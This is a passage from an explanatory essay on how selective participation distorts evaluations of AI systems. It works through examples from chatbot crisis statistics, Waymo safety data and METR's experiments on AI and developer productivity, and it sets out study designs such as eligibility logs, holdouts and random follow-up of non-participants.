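The fleet's rate is 2.0 after the pause in every case, while the total number of crashes could fall by 10 or rise by 30.

### Chatbot users in crisis

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

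These are rates of visible distress, not of harm done by the chatbot. Many of these people would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have received useful help. The number whom the chatbot fails is

weekly users × share in crisis × share of those who get a harmful answer.

OpenAI's percentages cover only the middle term. A safer model could reduce the last term while the published share stayed at 0.15%.

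OpenAI also cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can change the figures a lot. If software wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms among 800 million users, two thirds of the estimated 1.2 million. The count also depends on the time window. Over a month, it would stay at about 1.2 million if the same people showed these signs every week, but would be close to 5 million if they were different people each week.

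Growth can then lower the share while raising the count. The second row of this table is hypothetical.

| Users | Number per week | Share showing signs of suicidal planning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing users | 800 million | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| New users (hypothetical) | 400 million | 0.075% | 0.3 million |
| All users | 1.2 billion | 0.125% | 1.5 million |

The share falls by a sixth and the count rises by a quarter, although nobody's risk has changed. A company could truthfully report the fall while a critic truthfully reports the rise. With the mix of users held fixed, the share does not change, since it is still 0.15% among existing users.

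The new users could even hide a rise in the share among existing users. If that share rose to 0.17%, the overall share would be about 0.138%, still lower than before. Detecting this would require OpenAI to report figures separately by how long people had used the service, and ideally by age and country too.

The larger count is the number of people the company's safeguards must now handle. If the safeguards failed 5% of the time, they would fail 75,000 people a week instead of 60,000. The increase doesn't show that ChatGPT caused 300,000 more crises, because the new users already had their troubles when they started using it.

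### Harm that moves elsewhere

A provider's harm rate can also improve because harmed users leave, just as an error rate can improve when badly served groups stop using a system. Someone who deletes the app after a harmful conversation won't be among next week's users. If the harm becomes apparent a month later, the provider may never connect it with the conversation.

Bans and age checks remove people deliberately. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users, 2,000 of them in crisis, and gives harmful answers to 5% of those in crisis. Its operator then introduces an age check that excludes 100,000 teenagers, including 500 in crisis. Three hundred of those 500 move to a service with weaker safeguards, which gives harmful answers to 20% of users in crisis. The other 200 stop using chatbots.

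| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers on the first service | 100 | 75 |
| Rate per million users there | 100 | 83 |
| Harmful answers to the excluded teenagers elsewhere | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 135 |

The first service's rate falls by 17% while the total rises by 35%. The check reduces the total only if fewer than a quarter of the 500 teenagers (125) move to the other service.

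Studies of other platforms suggest that some people move but others stay. A 2017 study by Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues examined Reddit's 2015 ban of two hateful forums. More of the forums' users than expected left Reddit, and those who stayed reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80%. Data from Reddit alone could not show what users did after leaving.

Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two other Reddit communities to the websites they set up after Reddit acted against them. Their study, published in 2021, found that both communities became less active and attracted fewer newcomers. But in one of them, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, the remaining users' posts showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation. The move may therefore have reduced the number of people exposed while making things worse for those who followed.

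Age checks can redirect people too. David Lang and colleagues reported in 2025 that, after American states required pornography sites to verify ages, searches for the largest site that complied fell by about 51%. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by about 48%, and searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by about 24%. We can't calculate what share of users switched from these percentages, because each is relative to a different starting number of searches, and searches don't measure visits. None of the three studies concerns chatbots, but together they make it unreasonable to assume that everyone a provider excludes will stop, or that everyone will move elsewhere.

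### When a provider's rate speaks for the public

A provider's own harm rate is most informative about the public when its records include harm to people who aren't its customers. Waymo's records do this fairly well, because the company must report crashes that injure pedestrians or people in other cars, whether or not those people ever choose to ride with Waymo. A chatbot company sees messages but usually not what happens after the user closes the app, so its rate is less informative even about its own customers.

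The public's risk also depends on what the new activity replaces. At Waymo's published rates, one of its cars could drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes rose. But every Waymo mile that replaces no driving, because the passenger would have taken a train or stayed at home, adds risk. Waymo is therefore wrong to argue that its cars could increase crashes overall only if they raised total traffic by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic.

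Counting empty miles narrows Waymo's safety advantage. Zipper cites an estimate that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. If each passenger mile requires two Waymo miles, the rate is 1.34 injury crashes per million passenger miles, compared with 3.77 for a private car on the same streets. Total injury crashes would then fall if at least about 36% of passenger miles would otherwise have been by private car. This threshold is rough, and to tell whether it is met, a city would need to ask passengers how they would otherwise have traveled. Teoh and colleagues also warn that additional traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the population.

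Citywide injury totals include everyone, whichever car they choose. San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. Critics can fairly say that Waymo hasn't visibly made the city safer, but roadworks, policing and the amount of human driving also affect the total, so it can't show whether there would have been more injuries without Waymo.

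## Study designs that keep non-participants in view

Injury totals cover a whole city because police record crashes whether or not anyone is studying robotaxis. Most evaluators have no such records, so they must design their studies to learn something about the people who don't take part. Two experiments on AI and software developers show how hard this can be, since the developers who expected the most from AI were the least willing to participate.

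METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran both experiments. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report the earlier one in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large public software projects. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then simulated a coin flip for each task to determine whether the developer could use AI. It paid the developers $150 an hour, and they completed 246 tasks that took two hours on average. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

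METR began another experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can carry out whole programming tasks. The experiment covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Developers | Change in time per task when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
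|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) considers the late-2025 estimates unreliable. More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

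### Selection on expected benefit

Economists describe such choices with the Roy model, named after Andrew Roy, who wrote in 1951 about workers choosing whichever of hunting or fishing would earn them more. People who choose an option tend to be those who gain most from it, so their gains are a poor guide to what everyone else would gain.

A simple version shows which tasks a developer would withhold. Suppose a task takes T₁ hours with AI and T₀ hours without it, METR pays w dollars an hour, and the developer values an hour of their own time at v dollars. A developer who withholds the task does it with AI, unpaid, at a cost of v × T₁. A developer who submits it has an even chance of working T₁ or T₀ hours, each at a net cost of v − w. Submitting is the better choice if

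(T₀ − T₁) / (T₀ + T₁) < w / v.

Assume the developer values an hour at $100. If METR pays $150 an hour, the right-hand side is 1.5, and the developer submits every task because the left-hand side can never exceed 1. In the late-2025 experiment, METR paid only $50 an hour, which makes the right-hand side 0.5. The developer then withholds every task that would take more than three times as long without AI. The task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without has a left-hand side of 0.82, so the developer would submit it for $150 an hour but not for $50.

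METR paid developers less in the later experiment, which alone could have led them to withhold tasks even if AI had not improved. METR's interviews and surveys suggest that higher expectations of AI were the main cause, though it accepts that lower pay probably contributed. Because pay and expectations both changed between the experiments, the results can't separate their effects.

To see how withholding biases the estimate, suppose this developer has 100 tasks.

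| Tasks | Number | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Submitted at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small saving | 60 | 2 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Large saving | 40 | 4 | 1 | No |

AI would cut the time for all 100 tasks by 47%, from 280 hours to 148. An experiment that covered only the submitted tasks would find a 10% reduction.

This bias arises only if developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. If their expectations were no better than guesses, the tasks they withheld would be much like the ones they submitted. The early-2025 forecasts were badly wrong on average, but developers might still know which tasks AI helps more with.

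In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tested this with METR's data. AI saved an estimated 6% of the time across all tasks, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This fits the Roy model, but TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and did not calculate how much of the difference could be due to chance.

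TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those in the data that gained most from AI. This raised the estimated saving to about 20%. Half is probably too high for tasks, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least one task, not the share of tasks withheld. But the missing tasks may have larger savings than any in the data, so 20% is not an upper limit.

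Unfinished tasks can also bias the estimate of how much time AI saves. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. If a developer has ten tasks to do without AI, eight taking 2 hours and two taking 10, the average is 3.6 hours. If the developer gives up on the two long tasks, the average falls to 2 hours, and AI seems to save less time than it does. If developers instead give up on short, tedious tasks, AI seems to save more time than it does. An evaluator could use Lee's trimming to put bounds on this effect because the unfinished tasks were randomized, but trimming can't account for the withheld tasks, which never were.

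METR thinks its late-2025 estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup for these developers, and the withheld tasks support that view. But lower pay may have changed who joined. If it attracted less experienced developers, who benefited more from AI in earlier research, the estimated speedup would be too high for the kind of developer METR first studied. This effect is probably small, since the median participant had 10 years' experience.

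### Fixed tasks, shorter studies and randomised developers

Participants could not withhold tasks if researchers chose them. Becker and colleagues cite two experiments of this kind, in which AI made developers 56% and 21% faster. But the 56% came from writing a very basic web server, a task that probably appeared many times in AI models' training data. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's introduction of two coding agents, notes that experiments with set tasks may not resemble real work, while those that use developers' own work are more realistic but tend to be small.

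METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 study in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. No one had to work without AI, which removed the main reason for refusing to take part. However, the design measures only the advantage of one model over another, not how much faster people work with AI than without it.

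METR also suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. In the simple model above, a developer submits every task once the pay reaches the value of their time. Paying that much could be expensive, since 800 tasks averaging two hours would cost $80,000 at $50 an hour and $240,000 at $150. People may tolerate a week without AI more easily than several months, but a week is too short to study large projects or how people's use of AI changes as they gain experience.

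Another option is to randomise developers, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody then has a reason to withhold particular tasks, but people are even more likely to refuse to take part if they might lose AI altogether. The estimate is also less precise, because it no longer compares each developer with themselves. Suppose developers' average times per task typically differ by about 50%. With 57 developers split into two groups, those differences alone would make the 95% confidence interval extend about 26 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

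A lottery for AI access works better if researchers record everyone who enters, including those who leave when they learn the result. If 45 of 50 developers stay in the AI group and 30 of 50 stay in the group without AI, an evaluator can trim a third of those who stayed in the AI group and report bounds on the AI's effect. If researchers recruit only people who have already agreed to accept either result, they can't tell how many people that condition put off.

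### Which tasks to count

Even if nobody withheld a task, the size of the speedup would depend on which tasks researchers counted. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who does eight one-hour tasks a day, writing four documents and making four code changes. If AI halves the time for a code change, this workload takes six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%. But with AI the engineer makes eight code changes a day along with the four documents. That work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. Under METR's assumptions, the increase in the value of the work lies between these two figures.

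The gap widens as AI improves. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% on the old workload and 200% on the new one. In METR's example, the value of the work rises by 124%. People also start doing jobs that were never worth doing by hand. Building a dashboard in ten minutes instead of two days is a large speedup, but the dashboard may be worth little.

This makes METR's lower bound harder to interpret. Developers who choose tasks knowing that AI is available will tend to pick ones it does quickly, which exaggerates the gain in value. Withholding the tasks where AI would save the most time makes the gain look smaller. The estimate may well understate the speedup on developers' current work, but the data don't show whether it understates the gain in value.

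METR has also turned to surveys, asking 349 technical workers about AI in early 2026 (METR, 2026). The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. A survey doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but it misses people who don't reply, and only about 2% of those METR emailed did. Respondents' memories may also be unreliable. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable by March 2025, around the time METR's experiment was finding a slowdown. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that positive effects were more common in people's perceptions than in objective measurements.

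Company records don't rely on people's memory, but the number of people they cover can change. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from this that coding agents had at least doubled individual researchers' output, but others at METR dispute this. Anthropic divides the code by the number of people who contributed any in the past year. If 100 engineers each write 800 lines a day, and 100 salespeople then start writing 200 lines each with AI's help, the average falls from 800 to 500, although the engineers write as much as before. Kwa thinks such changes are unlikely to have distorted Anthropic's figure much. A bigger concern is that AI may use more lines of code to do the same job.

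### A log of everyone eligible

Evaluators can account for missing people or tasks only if they have a record of them. At the advice office, all 2,000 eligible people need to be listed before the AI adviser opens, with their lottery result and whatever staff already know about them. Without this list, staff at the branch with no AI know that 400 people came but not that 600 stayed away, so they cannot calculate weights or worst-case bounds.

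In a developer experiment, researchers could ask developers to list every task they plan to do that week, including those they won't submit, and to forecast how much AI would help with each. The forecasts would show whether developers mainly withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Public lists of open tasks couldn't replace this survey, because about half the tasks in the early-2025 experiment did not formally appear on them.

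The log also makes it possible to check the lottery. If a coin flip assigns people to two groups, the groups should be about the same size. With n₁ people in one group and n₀ in the other, the evaluator calculates

z = (n₁ − n₀) / √(n₁ + n₀).

Chance alone produces a z above 2 or below −2 only about one time in 20. Software companies, which run thousands of such experiments, call a larger imbalance a "sample ratio mismatch". It usually means something has gone wrong, such as a page crashing for one group before it can record a visit.

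At the office, the check should pass for eligible people, since each branch has 1,000. It fails for visitors, since 600 came to one branch and 400 to the other. That gives a z of 6.3, and chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a billion lotteries. The lottery worked correctly, so the difference arose because the adviser changed who came.

In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten (z = 1.7), though this is approximate because METR assigned 25 of the tasks by a different method. Developers may have abandoned slightly more of the tasks they had to do without AI. But Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who hadn't accidentally left tasks out, and the tasks developers dropped on purpose did not look unusual.

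Counting only completed tasks is a weak check. Suppose an experiment assigns 400 tasks to each group, and developers finish 380 with AI and 340 without. The difference in counts has a z-score of 1.5, which is not statistically significant. But an evaluator with a log of assigned tasks can compare completion rates of 95% and 85%, a difference that chance would almost never produce. Neither check can detect tasks that developers withheld before random assignment. Equal totals can also hide opposite changes in who takes part, as when the promise of AI assessment attracted women and deterred men.

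### Random holdouts

A holdout is a randomly chosen group that keeps the old service after everyone else gets the new one. The timing of the random draw affects what the holdout can measure. If the office draws the holdout from everyone eligible, before anyone decides whether to visit, it can measure how the AI adviser changes the number of visitors, but the mix of people who visit will differ between the two groups.

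The office could instead draw the holdout by lottery from people who have already arrived at the AI branch. Of the 600 visitors, 300 see the AI adviser and get wrong advice 25% of the time. The other 300 see only human staff and get wrong advice 30% of the time. The difference is the correct −5 percentage points, without weights or bounds, because both groups had chosen to come before the lottery.

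The method fails if people leave when they learn they won't get the AI adviser. About 100 of the 300 people in the holdout came only for the adviser. If all of them leave, the remaining 200 have an error rate of 20%, and the adviser again seems harmful. The developers in METR's study behaved similarly.

An office that can measure both who comes for advice and how good the advice is should hold two lotteries. It should first choose at random which eligible people to tell about the AI adviser, to measure how many people the adviser draws in. It should then choose at random which of the people who arrive will use the adviser, to measure how it changes the quality of the advice they get.

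### Outcomes measured outside the system

Sometimes another organisation already records a useful outcome for participants and non-participants alike. In the hiring experiment with recorded interviews, which began in 2024, Avery and colleagues had interview scores for only 1,019 of 3,296 applicants, because most applicants dropped out or never had a recorded interview. A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found career outcomes for 2,646, including people who had never completed an interview.

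These records cover 80% of applicants, compared with 31% for the interview scores. For a yes-or-no outcome such as having a job, the worst-case bounds would be 20 percentage points wide instead of 69. Judging by the published counts, the researchers found records for about 82% of the applicants with interview scores and 80% of the rest, so completing an interview made little difference to whether someone's career could be traced. But people without a LinkedIn profile may have had worse careers, and career outcomes don't measure the same thing as interview scores.

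For the advice office, court records could show which eligible people lost their homes. Suppose this happens to 10% of people who get wrong advice, 2% of those who get correct advice and 6% of those who get none. Then about 50 people per 1,000 lose their homes without the AI adviser and 48 with it. This comparison includes the people who stayed away and measures an outcome that matters more than an error score. With 1,000 people per branch, though, chance could move the difference by 19 in either direction. The office would need about 90,000 people per branch to reduce that margin to 2. The effect is so small because many eligible people never see an adviser, and many of those who do would have kept their homes anyway.

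A whole company's progress is another outcome that doesn't depend on who volunteers for an experiment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this outcome. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

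That estimate includes the work of researchers who would never agree to give up AI. But METR had no version of Anthropic without AI for comparison, so it had to judge how much of the change had other causes. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

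### Following up a random sample of absentees

If nobody else records the outcome, evaluators can concentrate on following up a small sample of non-participants. The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this in 1946 for postal surveys, where researchers could send interviewers to some of the people who hadn't replied.

At the branch without AI, 600 people stayed away. Staff choose 60 of them at random and persuade all 60 to come, by offering evening appointments, paying for travel or visiting them at home. The expected result is 24 cases of wrong advice, or 40%. Visitors make up 40% of eligible people and absentees 60%, so the estimate for everyone is

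0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 40% = 32%,

which is the true rate. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly 8 points on either side, from about 24% to 40%, while the worst-case bounds run from 8% to 68%. Staff don't need to know why people stayed away, record the difficulty of their cases or assume anything about normal curves.

The sample of absentees has to be random. If staff telephone all 600 absentees and stop when 60 agree to come, they will mostly get people who nearly came the first time. If these people resemble those the AI adviser draws in, their error rate is 50% and the estimate for everyone is 38%. The extra effort to reach absentees also must not affect the quality of the advice. A home visit that gives an adviser twice as long with each case would make the error rate among absentees look too low.

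Some people will still refuse. Suppose 45 of the 60 come and 18 of them get wrong advice. The other 15 could all have got correct advice or all have got wrong advice, so the error rate in the sample is between 18 and 33 of 60, or 30% to 55%. The rate for everyone is then between 26% and 41%, before allowing for chance. In general,

width of the bounds = share of people absent × share of the sample who refuse,

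which here is 60% × 25%, or 15 points. It is therefore better to persuade nearly everyone in a small sample than half of a large one. If 10% of the sample refuse, the bounds are 6 points wide, and if half refuse they are 30 points wide, however many people the staff contact.

Comparing the branches requires more follow-up. If staff also follow up 60 of the 400 absentees at the AI branch, the expected estimate there is 27%, so the adviser's effect is again −5 points. But the confidence interval runs from about −14 to +4. To narrow it to about 5 points on either side, staff would have to persuade roughly 250 absentees at each branch to take part.

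The same approach could work for programming tasks. Researchers could ask developers to list the tasks they withhold, pick a few at random and pay much more for only those. If paid more than about $82 an hour, the developer who values an hour at $100 would include the task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

### The cost and ethics of withholding a useful system

Holdouts and experiments without AI deprive some people of a system that may help them. Per 1,000 eligible people, the branch without AI gives 130 fewer pieces of correct advice and 70 fewer pieces of wrong advice than the AI branch. If the office already knew these figures, a lottery would be hard to justify.

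Before an evaluation, though, people are often surer of a benefit than they should be. METR's developers were confident that AI had saved them time in early 2025, and the economists and AI experts METR asked predicted savings of nearly 40%. An organisation that skipped the experiment because the benefit seemed obvious would have been wrong about those developers. Withholding a system is easier to defend when there is real doubt about whether it works, or when there isn't enough for everyone and a lottery is a fair way to share it. An office that must open branches one at a time anyway can choose the order at random.

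A smaller holdout limits the harm but makes the estimate of the adviser's effect less precise. Suppose 6,000 people visit the AI branch and the office assigns half of them to a holdout served only by human staff. Those 3,000 people get about 150 more pieces of wrong advice than they would have with the adviser. A 5% holdout reduces that number to about 15, but it raises the margin of error on the adviser's effect from 2.3 to 5.3 percentage points, which is too large to establish that a 5-point effect is real.

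For some systems, even a small holdout is unacceptable. A chatbot company that believes a new safeguard protects suicidal users shouldn't withhold it from a random 5% of them to improve its statistics. It could instead compare two versions of the safeguard, much as METR compared two models. When a service is optional, the provider can leave it open to everyone and invite a random group to use it.

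A holdout is easiest to run when a system is new, before people have come to depend on it. METR expects experiments to become more expensive as working without AI takes more effort, and those who still agree to take part will be less and less typical.

People who stayed away may not want the office to keep a record of them, look them up in court files or visit them at home. Persuading them to come can also hurt them, because some get wrong advice (24 of the 60 absentees at the branch without AI, while the other 36 get correct advice). If wrong advice does one and a half times as much harm as correct advice does good, the harm cancels out the good. The office can avoid most of that harm by checking these cases the same day and telling people about any mistake before they act on it. It also needs to record the original advice for the evaluation.
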